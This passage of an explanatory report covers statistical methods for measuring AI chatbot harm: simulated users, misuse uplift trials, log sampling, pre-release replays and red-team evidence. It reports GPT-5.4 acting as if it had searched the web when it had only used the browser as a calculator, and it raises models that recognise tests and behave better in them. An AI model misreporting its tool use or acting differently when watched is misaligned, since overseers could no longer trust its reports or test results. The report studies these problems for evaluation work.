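A trial with a thousand people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the patient instead. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) do this on a large scale in *HEV Generative Sandbox*. They used a model to generate about 1,000 test questions in each of six fields, including medicine and law, and removed faulty ones by hand. Their system simulates four types of user: one who works with every safeguard in place, an ordinary user, one whose messages contain random disturbances, and an attacker. The overall risk with attackers was 4.3 times that with fully safeguarded users, and legal questions carried nearly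 three times the risk of encyclopaedic ones.

Liu and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying how often a risky situation arises, how likely a user is to send a message that leads to trouble, and how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. The second factor depends on the share of each type of user and on what each type would write. A simulation needs very few resources to work out the consequences of assumptions about both, but evidence for those assumptions has to come from real people.

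Bean and colleagues compared simulated users, played by models, with human participants. The simulated users did better, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. One would expect this if simulated patients are too articulate. Suppose the health chatbot gives bad advice in 1% of urgent cases when the patient mentions the crucial symptom and in 20% when the patient leaves it out. If simulated patients mention it 90% of the time, the failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If real patients mention it only half the time, the rate is 10.5%.

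Simulated users are still useful for finding faults. They can try thousands of variations overnight, and a dangerous answer to a plausible message is a fault even if a simulated user wrote the message. They can also warn engineers early when a new version gets worse. But before using them to estimate a rate, the company should give the same cases to a few hundred people and to the simulation, and compare the results case by case. Similar averages would not be enough, because a simulation could underestimate how well people do with headaches and overestimate how well they do with strokes.

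### Cost, ethics and artificial tasks

Reviewing the dialogues may cost more than recruiting the testers. If a nurse needs six minutes to read a dialogue, 1,000 dialogues take 100 hours, or 200 if two nurses read each one. It therefore makes sense to try the task on about 20 people first. That is too few to establish a rate, but enough to reveal problems such as a question that everybody misunderstands.

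Most tests with people last less than an hour, so they cannot detect harms that take longer to develop. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from effects that follow over time, such as changes in users' behaviour. After ten good answers, a patient may stop phoning the doctor and then trust an eleventh that is wrong. NIST's pilot could not have detected this because its rules required each application to start every session in the same state. The health company could follow a smaller group for several months and ask, with their consent, when and why they sought care.

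Testers' stated intentions are also weak evidence of what they would actually do. Calling an ambulance in real life may lead to a large bill or an embarrassing false alarm, but ticking that option on a questionnaire has no such consequences. Testers who know that the case is invented may therefore choose more cautiously than they would in life. This affects both groups in a trial, so the difference between the groups is probably more trustworthy than either group's error rate.

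The most realistic trial would assign people with real symptoms to the chatbot, but it would also be the hardest to justify. An ethics committee would probably want a clinician to read the conversations live and step in when the advice was dangerous. This would protect the patients, but the company couldn't observe what they would have done without the intervention, so it could count interventions instead. Invented cases are less dangerous, but testers may remember bad advice, such as stretching to treat a numb arm, so each session should end with the correct advice.

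### Uplift trials for misuse

When the concern is misuse, the researchers want to know whether a system helps people do harm that they could not otherwise do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an experiment with three conditions. In one, people work with ordinary tools such as a search engine. In another, the AI system works alone, and in the third, people work with the system. The main measure is the uplift ratio,

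*U* = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it).

An uplift ratio of 1 means that the system made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. Testing the AI alone helps to show whether people contributed anything or just passed on its output. A second measure, the synergy ratio, divides the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. In the British medical trial, the uplift ratio for naming a condition was no higher than 1, and the synergy ratio was below 0.345 / 0.949, or about 0.36. These results were disappointing for a medical assistant, but similar results would be welcome in a misuse trial because they would suggest that the system didn't help people cause harm.

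The uplift ratio is easy to understand but can mislead when few people succeed without AI. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 20% to 60% gives only 3, even though it adds ten times as many successes. If nobody succeeds without AI but somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which the framework treats as a warning that the system has created a new capability. In a small trial, this result could occur by chance. If 5% of people can do the task without AI, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 people in a comparison group will succeed.

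Small trials can also give false reassurance. Suppose two of 20 people succeed with ordinary tools and five of 20 succeed with AI. The success rate is 2.5 times as high with AI, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 11. The result is therefore compatible with no help from AI and with a more than tenfold increase in success. A press release could accurately report no significant difference even though the trial had not ruled out a large effect.

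*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that in this field it is worse to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm. A trial should therefore be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern. Researchers who claim that a system is safe should have to show that any effect is below a limit they set in advance. The published evidence is weak by these standards. The paper's review of studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta found missing control conditions, samples that were too small, and methods too different for the results to be compared.

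Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills. The framework suggests first checking that performance on a substitute task predicts performance on other, similar tasks. It gives an *R*² above 0.25 on new data as an example of a sufficient standard. This is a low standard because it could leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and the dangerous task would remain untested. Volunteers may also differ from real attackers, who could have stronger motives and many months to work.

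Large trials can take months, and the developer may release another model before they finish. Under the framework, developers would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then forecast each new model's uplift from its scores. They would keep trials with people for spot checks and for models whose forecast exceeds a set limit. This would save a great deal of time, but it needs results from many comparable trials, and few exist. The British trial is also a reason for frequent spot checks, because the models' excellent results on their own were a poor guide to what people could do with them.

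## Measuring how often harm occurs in real conversations

Trials with invented cases show what people do with a chatbot's advice. The health company also needs to know how often patients bring real emergencies to its chatbot, and what the chatbot tells them. For that it needs records of real conversations, which are the most direct evidence of prevalence because nobody has to guess what patients would type.

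### Where the conversations come from

Researchers have three main sources:

| Source | What it covers | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Most use of a product, minus what the company deletes or excludes | The company and anyone it lets in |
| Public collections | Conversations of people who agreed to publication | Anyone |
| Donated histories | Months or years of use by a few hundred volunteers | The researchers who collected them |

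Company logs are by far the largest source, but published figures may cover only part of them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), for example, covers messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans but not the programming tool Codex or the products for businesses and schools, so it understates use at work and in education.

WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Its creators gave people free access to the models in return for permission to publish the conversations. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) counted more than 2.6 million users in the collection, nearly 95% of whom had only one conversation. They also warn that people may behave differently when they know researchers will read what they type. For example, a patient might not mention the drinking or extra tablets that make a symptom urgent.

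Karnam and colleagues therefore asked 300 people to request their own ChatGPT histories, using the right of access in EU data protection law, and share them. The histories contained 138,231 conversations, some dating back to December 2022. The conversations averaged six exchanges, compared with 2.6 among a sample of WildChat's most persistent users. The longer records are more useful for studying harms that build up over weeks, such as a growing habit of asking the chatbot instead of a doctor.

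### From a log to a rate

A company can't have its staff read millions of conversations, and few users would want it to. Language models can do the reading instead. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used this approach at Anthropic to study whether its model Claude might undermine people's grasp of reality or their control over their own decisions. The work went as follows:

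1. The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations at random from one week in December 2025 on Claude's consumer service.
2. A small, cheap model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It also discarded those in which the user had malicious aims.
3. A larger model graded the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" on a written scale for each kind of harm.
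4. The larger model described the behaviour it had found. A program then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone at length, so that staff could read about patterns rather than people.
5. The researchers calculated the share of conversations at each grade, with a margin for chance.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of disempowerment. For instance, a conversation had severe potential to distort a person's view of reality if Claude confirmed their delusion about a government plot.

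About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort reality. Fewer had severe potential to distort value judgements or actions, but each type occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed a user in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis.

Users appeared to have already adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and to have taken actions at odds with their values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because users who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

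Because the sample is so large, chance could move the figure of 0.076% by only about 0.004 percentage points. The model's grading errors matter much more. When the researchers compared its grades with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, and this test counts a moderate conversation graded "severe" as a success, so it is weak evidence that the severe rate is accurate. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of the 1,140 cases. The first screen would lower the count instead, because it kept only about 90% of the conversations it should have kept.

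The rates differed greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development. These percentages include moderate cases, so they aren't comparable with the severe rate of 0.076%. Software made up about 40% of the sample, which lowered the overall rate. If the people who use Claude for programming all moved to a separate product, the overall rate on the consumer service would rise sharply without any change in Claude's answers. A company should therefore publish rates by subject as well as a total.

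### Messages, conversations and users

Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI has counted users and messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates of how often ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of a crisis:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide (definitions differ) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
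| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rate per user is higher than the rate per message because a single message is enough to count a user, even if most of that person's other messages are about something else. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

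The period also matters, because 0.15% of users a week could be anywhere from 0.15% a year, if the same people are in crisis every week, to nearly 8% a year, if they are different people each week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the earlier rate still held then, about 1.35 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

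These figures count people in distress, whom ChatGPT may have answered well, so none of them is a harm rate. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Multiplying the 9% of failures by the 0.15% of users would be meaningless, because OpenAI chose test conversations that models were likely to fail on, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

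OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use, but it gave only this relative change. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, so outsiders can't work out how many people in crisis received a bad answer. The standard for judging answers is also uncertain, since the clinicians who graded them agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

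Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports more recent figures from another test. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These rates are per response, so the share of long conversations in which the newer models fail at least once could be well above 1%.

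The unit also affects what a judge can detect. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread over several messages or hidden in an otherwise ordinary conversation, and a judge that reads one message at a time will miss them. The health company should have its judge read whole conversations, and should report the rate per user as well as the rate per conversation.

### A two-stage sample of the log

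The health company's automated judge flagged 1.09% of the week's conversations. The nurses read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and found that 83 were harmful. To check for harmful conversations the judge had missed, they also read a random 2,000 of the 989,110 it had not flagged, and found none.

With *f* for the share of conversations that the judge flags, *a* for the harmful share of the flagged ones and *b* for the harmful share of the rest, the harm rate is

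*H* = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*.

The flagged conversations contribute about 0.09%, and the sample of 2,000 suggests that the rest add nothing.

But finding no harm in 2,000 conversations doesn't prove that *b* is zero. If *b* were 0.15%, the nurses would still have a 5% chance of finding none. The unflagged conversations could therefore include nearly 1,500 harmful ones a week, more than the flagged ones do. The company should report a rate of about 0.09%, possibly as high as 0.24%. In this invented case, the judge missed 100 harmful conversations, and the nurses had about an 82% chance of seeing none of them.

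The nurses could instead have read 3,000 conversations drawn at random from the whole log. They would have expected to find three harmful ones, which would put the upper limit on the rate at about 0.26%, close to the two-stage sample's 0.24%. The lower limit would be about 0.03%, compared with about 0.07% from the two-stage sample. The two-stage sample also gives the engineers 83 harmful conversations to learn from.

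To lower the upper limit, the company can look for missed cases where they are most likely to be. Advice can delay urgent care only if somebody has a symptom. Suppose a simple filter selects the one in five unflagged conversations that mention a symptom. If the nurses draw their sample of 2,000 from those conversations and again find nothing, the most that the unflagged conversations could add falls from 0.15% to 0.03%. This works only if the filter misses very few symptoms, and it may miss some because patients describe them in unexpected ways.

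Two-stage sampling reduces patients' privacy, because the nurses have to read what patients wrote. The company can remove names, limit the reading to a few nurses and tell patients about it when they sign up. Reading only the conversations of patients who agree better protects those who don't, but may miss the most sensitive cases. The company still needs people to read some conversations, because otherwise it couldn't know how often its judge is wrong.

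### What a log leaves out

A conversation log ends when the patient closes the app. If the chatbot tells a man with a numb arm to stretch, the log looks the same whether he recovered, ignored the advice or had a stroke that evening. The company could message him the next day to ask whether he saw a doctor, but the patients who were harmed most are among the least likely to reply. With patients' consent, it could compare conversations with hospital records, which would be slow but would give much better evidence of consequences.

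The company also decides which figures the public sees. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. The main figures, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, were average use of less than 15 minutes a day and fewer than 2% of teenagers using the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. On the same day the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported on more than a dozen accounts it had created to test the teenage version. When these accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all.

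OpenAI replied that much of the testing might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, which can take hours. Common Sense Media said that it had linked some of the accounts for long enough, and that none of those produced a timely alert. A dozen test accounts can't show how often alerts fail for real families, but OpenAI could show this by publishing the share of alerts that reached parents within, say, an hour.

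### Who donates their conversations

If no law gives outsiders access to the logs, they can ask users to donate their conversation histories. The researchers who proposed this in Tech Policy Press in 2023 wanted companies to supply the histories, because browser tools that copy conversations from a web page are expensive and can rarely capture what people do on their phones.

Most people still decline to donate their ChatGPT histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) drew on an earlier study that had sought donations from people who do paid online surveys and use ChatGPT at least once a week. Of the 2,884 who were eligible, 767 (about 27%) completed the study and donated their histories.

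Sehgal and colleagues later asked the 767 history donors to also donate the records of their survey work, and 425 agreed. These 425 used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who didn't take part again, which gives some reassurance that the second request didn't skew the sample. But the comparison leaves out the 2,117 people who never donated a history, the group that could most easily differ.

Chat histories are still worth collecting because they can reveal use that people don't report. The researchers measured how often people use ChatGPT to answer surveys meant for humans. Among 408 donors, 68% had done so at least once, but ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the donors accounted for 64% of the cases. In a broader sample of survey workers who were asked directly, only 11% admitted ever having used AI for this. About 63% of that sample used ChatGPT weekly,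 so if they had behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole sample should have said yes. The donors may be unusual, but the size of the gap suggests that people forget or conceal a good deal of this use when asked.

People who donate their chat histories can differ from other users in ways that matter for measuring harm. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. They offered an extra $20 for chat histories, and 237 people accepted. These donors were more often single, had used the service for longer, disclosed more about themselves to chatbots and reported lower well-being. According to the paper's text, donors also used the service more intensively, but its regression table shows the opposite.

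A study based on these 237 people would probably overestimate how common distress is among users as a whole. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences with a statistical model of who donates, but such a model depends on assumptions about the differences that nobody measured. Donors could also choose which conversations to share and black out parts of them. This is the right way to treat volunteers, but it may remove the passages a harm study needs.

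The 300 people who gave their ChatGPT histories to Karnam and colleagues were also unlikely to represent users in general. Each had held at least 100 conversations, 61% were men, and only four were 65 or older, which is too few to show how a chatbot handles strokes in old age.

The health company could learn more about its donors than most researchers can. If it invited a random sample of account holders to donate their histories to a university, it could compare those who agreed with those who refused by age, language, number of conversations and how often its judge had flagged their conversations. If the judge had flagged 2% of the donors' conversations and 1% of everybody else's, the university would know roughly how far off its results might be, without anyone reading the conversations of those who refused.

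### Failures that users report

A transcript may not show what the user was trying to do. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that lets a community of users record this information. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user fills in a short form about its purpose, how it went and how satisfied they were, and attaches a link to the transcript. Other communities can change the questions to suit their concerns.

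In a two-week pilot, 26 students submitted 206 reports, of which the researchers analysed 194. The average satisfaction score was 4.19 out of 5, yet the students had failed to get what they wanted in 23.1% of the conversations. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one, which suggests that a long conversation can be a sign of trouble, though a company might read it as a sign of interest.

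The 23.1% doesn't measure prevalence, because the students chose which conversations to report. Ojewale and colleagues asked them for conversations that seemed worth reflecting on, good or bad, and told them not to submit anything sensitive. The system works best for explaining failures, and a group of diabetes patients could use it to show the health company problems that its nurses hadn't thought of.

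Users can report only the failures they notice. In the Anthropic study, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A person may be just as pleased when a chatbot tells them that their numb arm is nothing to worry about. A health company that relied on complaints would hear mainly about rude or useless answers.

Counts of published reports are even harder to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. If reports of delayed care rise from 20 to 30 a month while the number of conversations doubles, reports per conversation have fallen by a quarter. But that could be because people have grown tired of reporting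 rather than because harm has become less common.

Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts begin with a question in a fixed form that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts and over what period. The health company might ask, "Of the conversations in Spanish each week in which a patient describes symptoms that need care within hours, in how many does the chatbot's advice delay that care?" This wording makes it hard to change the unit later without anyone noticing.

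Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. They searched a public incident database, which collects news reports, and counted two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. A real increase of that size is hard to believe. Three of the twelve matching entries for 2025 were composite accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users, so the increase probably reflects differences in the sources more than changes in the chatbots. The researchers treat such counts only as a lower bound on the harm.

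### Replaying real conversations before release

Logs, donations and reports all measure harm after it has happened. A developer can estimate harm earlier by testing a new model on old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next answer. Automated graders count how often the answers show each kind of misbehaviour, and other programs search the answers for new kinds. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

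OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases in the GPT-5 series. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7 in 100,000. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted the direction correctly in 7 of the 13.

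The most careful trial forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although the forecasts included a change they had made to the procedure after the model's release. In the comparison they had planned, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed. For eight of the 11 behaviours that changed substantially, the replays were more accurate than the assumption.

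One forecast was far too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The rate predicted from replays was 1.7 in every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the live product, which engineers can reduce, and found that changes in what users asked mattered less.

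Replays are also hard to recognise as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with about 99% or more of conventional tests.

A close match between forecast and outcome doesn't prove that the graders are right, because the same graders produced both numbers. Any kind of harm they overlook will be missing both before and after the release. The sample also leaves out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat to ask about an embarrassing symptom, and they may attach a photograph of a rash.

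Outsiders can run a weaker version of the test with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. About 64% of the time, the replays correctly showed which of two models would behave better. That is too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model, but it could help an outside auditor choose what to examine first.

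OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000, so it still needs red teaming for rare catastrophes. The health chatbot's harm is much more common, at about one answer in 5,000. If the company behind the chatbot replayed 100,000 messages on a new version no safer than the old one, it could expect about 20 harmful answers, which its judge and nurses would have to find.

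A replay produces only the next answer, which would be a problem for the company, though OpenAI mostly avoided it. If the new version responds to the man with the numb arm by asking how long it has lasted, no patient can reply, so the company cannot learn what advice would have followed. Williams and colleagues gained little by continuing the conversations in early experiments, but a grader can often recognise a lie or forbidden content in a single answer, whereas recognising advice that delays care may take several. The company could check a simulated patient against real ones and then have it reply, or ask the nurses whether the chatbot asked the right question.

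## Working out how many tests are needed

Replaying 100,000 messages would give the health company some harmful answers to study, but most tests are much smaller, and a test of a few hundred messages could easily produce none. A null result, in which nobody observes any harmful behaviour, may be strong evidence of safety or almost worthless, depending mainly on the number of tests and the rarity of the harm. The company can calculate how strong the evidence would be before testing begins.

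### When a test finds no harm

Suppose each test has the same probability *p* of producing harm, and no test affects another. The chance that *n* tests all pass is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

At a harm rate of 1%, 299 tests bring this chance just below 5%. At 0.1%, the health chatbot's rate per conversation, it takes 2,995 tests. A harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many tests.

After a null result, the company can turn the calculation round and ask how high the harm rate could still be. The usual limit is the rate at which a null result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

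*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 and advised surgeons to remember it whenever they read that an operation had caused no complications.

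Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. A system that gives no harmful answer to any of them could still have a harm rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the health company had read 520 random conversations and found nothing wrong, it could not have ruled out 5,700 harmful conversations a week. At the chatbot's true harm rate of 0.1%, the company would have had a 59% chance of finding nothing.

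The usual margin of error, which relies on the bell curve, does not work when tests produce few or no failures. With no failures, the margin is zero, as if the company had proved the chatbot harmless. With one failure in 520 tests, it gives a range from −0.18% to 0.57%, whereas an exact calculation gives 0.005% to about 1.1%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against bell-curve error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For rare harms, even a few thousand questions may be too few, because the approximation needs a reasonable number of failures.

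The limit of 0.57% is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose the company has run 100 clean tests for dangerous drug combinations, which gives a limit of 3%, and has measured a rate of 0.5% for missed heart attacks. If it ranked the two problems by their upper limits, it might spend its money on drug combinations only because it had tested them less. The paper recommends combining the test result with what people already know about the risk. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of how to represent ignorance. Two standard methods give estimates of 0.19% and 0.10% from the same 520 clean tests.

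All these figures are correct only if the judge catches every failure and the tests are a random sample of the conversations the company wants to draw conclusions about. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the company needs 3,328 tests instead of 2,995.

### Limiting a rate, comparing systems and changing a belief

A company that wants to show that its chatbot's harm rate is below 0.1% could run 2,995 tests and require all of them to pass. But a chatbot with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have at least one failure 78% of the time. With 20,000 tests, the company could allow up to 12 failures. A chatbot at the 0.1% limit would then pass less than 5% of the time, and the chatbot at 0.05% would pass 79% of the time.

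Comparing two systems usually takes more tests still, because chance affects both results. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. If *p*₁ is the higher harm rate and *p*₀ the lower, the number of tests needed for each system is approximately

*n* = 6.18 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The factor 6.18 corresponds to a power of 80% and a 5% chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. With this factor, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires 3,679 tests per system, the figure Kaur reports. Testing for a change in either direction raises the number to 4,670. In Kaur's simulations, AdvBench had a power of only 22.6% for this comparison, and the largest of the eight test sets, with 2,100 questions, had 59.3%.

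Detecting a large difference takes far fewer tests. The health company's engineers cut failures from 60 to 15 in 500 messages, or from 12% to 3%. By the same formula, about 100 messages per version would have been enough to detect that change.

The company may instead want to know how far a null result should change its mind. Suppose it thinks the harm rate is either 0.1%, which would be too high, or 0.05%, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a null result is its probability under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

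Λ = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]^*n*.

Multiplying the odds that the chatbot is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. For 520 clean tests, Λ is 0.77. If the company began with even odds, its probability that the chatbot is unsafe falls only from 50% to 44%.

The table gives the number of tests needed for each task. In the last three rows, the acceptable or improved rate is set at half the rate at the top of the column.

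| Task | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the chance of missing the harm below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds that the system is unsafe tenfold with a null result | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut those odds a hundredfold with a null result | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Detect a halving of the rate with 80% power (tests per system) | 3,679 | About 37,000 | About 371,000 |

AdvBench is therefore large enough to cut the odds tenfold for a harm with a rate of 1%, but far too small to compare two systems at that rate. Kaur uses this to argue that safety benchmarks should not be dismissed altogether.

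### The limits of a null result

If a null result has to multiply the odds by no more than some threshold *τ*, the company needs about

*n* = −ln *τ* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

clean tests. This formula also gives the lowest harm rate that a fixed budget can deal with. If the company can afford *N* tests and the acceptable rate is half the higher one, that rate is about −2 ln *τ* / *N*. With 100,000 tests, a null result can halve the odds only if the higher rate is at least 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. To cut the odds a hundredfold, the higher rate must be at least one in 11,000.

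Below that limit, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The arithmetic is right, but "impossible" here means that a null result would not meet the chosen threshold. If the two possible rates were one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, then 100,000 tests without a failure would still lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 38%. The limit also depends on the scoring rule. A judge who counted near misses, such as advice that mentioned urgent care only at the end, would record more failures and might make a rare problem detectable.

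The number of tests needed depends heavily on the two rates chosen. If the acceptable rate were 0.09% instead of 0.05%, cutting the odds tenfold would take about 23,000 tests rather than 4,602. The real rate may also differ from both.

Kaur derives the threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let *O* be the odds before testing that the system is unsafe. Release makes sense once the odds have fallen to 1/*L*, so

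*τ* = 1 / (*L* × *O*).

If an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds start even, *τ* is 0.01. The health company would then need 9,204 clean tests for the evidence to favour a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% strongly enough to justify release.

This approach makes a company state how bad a mistake would be, but the result also depends heavily on the company's initial confidence. Under the same rule, a company that began 99% sure its chatbot was safe would need only 21 clean tests, while one whose red team had persuaded it that there was an 80% chance of a problem would need nearly 12,000. Someone with no stake in the release should therefore set the starting probability, or the company should show how many tests are needed for several starting probabilities.

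Kaur also finds that when harm is fairly common, a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. Suppose the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, with each equally likely at first. If 520 tests produce no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If they produce one failure, it still falls, to 13%, because even the safer system should fail two or three times. When the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%. These comparisons concern only the rate, and engineers could still use the failure to find something to repair.

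### A red-team campaign as a single test

Red teamers adapt each message to the last reply, so 100 messages from one expert are not 100 independent tests. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial has to start afresh, with a different tester who knows nothing of the first one's attempts. Counting each of the 100 messages as a trial would make the evidence appear 100 times larger than it is.

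A campaign that finds nothing is evidence of safety only if it would have been more likely to find something in an unsafe system. Let *c*₁ be its chance of success against an unsafe system and *c*₀ its chance against an acceptably safe one. Each independent failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

(1 − *c*₁) / (1 − *c*₀).

The table shows what happens to a probability that starts at 50%:

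| Success against an unsafe system | Success against a safe system | Multiplier | After one failed campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% | 12% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

All three campaigns have the same attack success rate against unsafe systems, but one failure of the campaign in the top row is slightly stronger evidence of safety than five failures of the campaign in the row below. A benchmark distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence as that single failure.

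That comparison makes red teaming look better than it is, because the two methods suit different questions. A chatbot with a harm rate of 0.05% still has plenty of failures to find, and a good red team would probably break it as easily as one with a rate of 0.1%. Red teaming can distinguish systems much better when testers can find hardly any failures in the safe one, for example when the question is whether a filter stops skilled attackers from getting weapons instructions.

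To learn *c*₁, the company needs a positive control, which is a system known to be unsafe. It could use an old version of the chatbot that missed strokes whenever patients blamed their symptoms on sleep, and count how many separate teams find the fault without being told. If no team finds this known fault, their failure to find one in the new version means little. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

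A small control experiment gives only a rough estimate of *c*₁. If nine of ten teams succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If *c*₁ is 55% and *c*₀ is 10%, a failed campaign only halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Measuring *c*₀ is even harder, because it requires a system that everyone accepts as safe. If the new model recognises tests and behaves better in them, but the control does not, the experiment will overstate the red team's effectiveness against the new model.

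### Related prompts and repeated answers

The formulas for benchmarks assume independent tests, but test writers often produce many versions of the same question. If the chatbot handles one message about a numb arm well, it will probably handle a reworded one well too. The design effect measures how much information this costs. For groups of *m* related tests, with a correlation of *ρ* between results in the same group, it is

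1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

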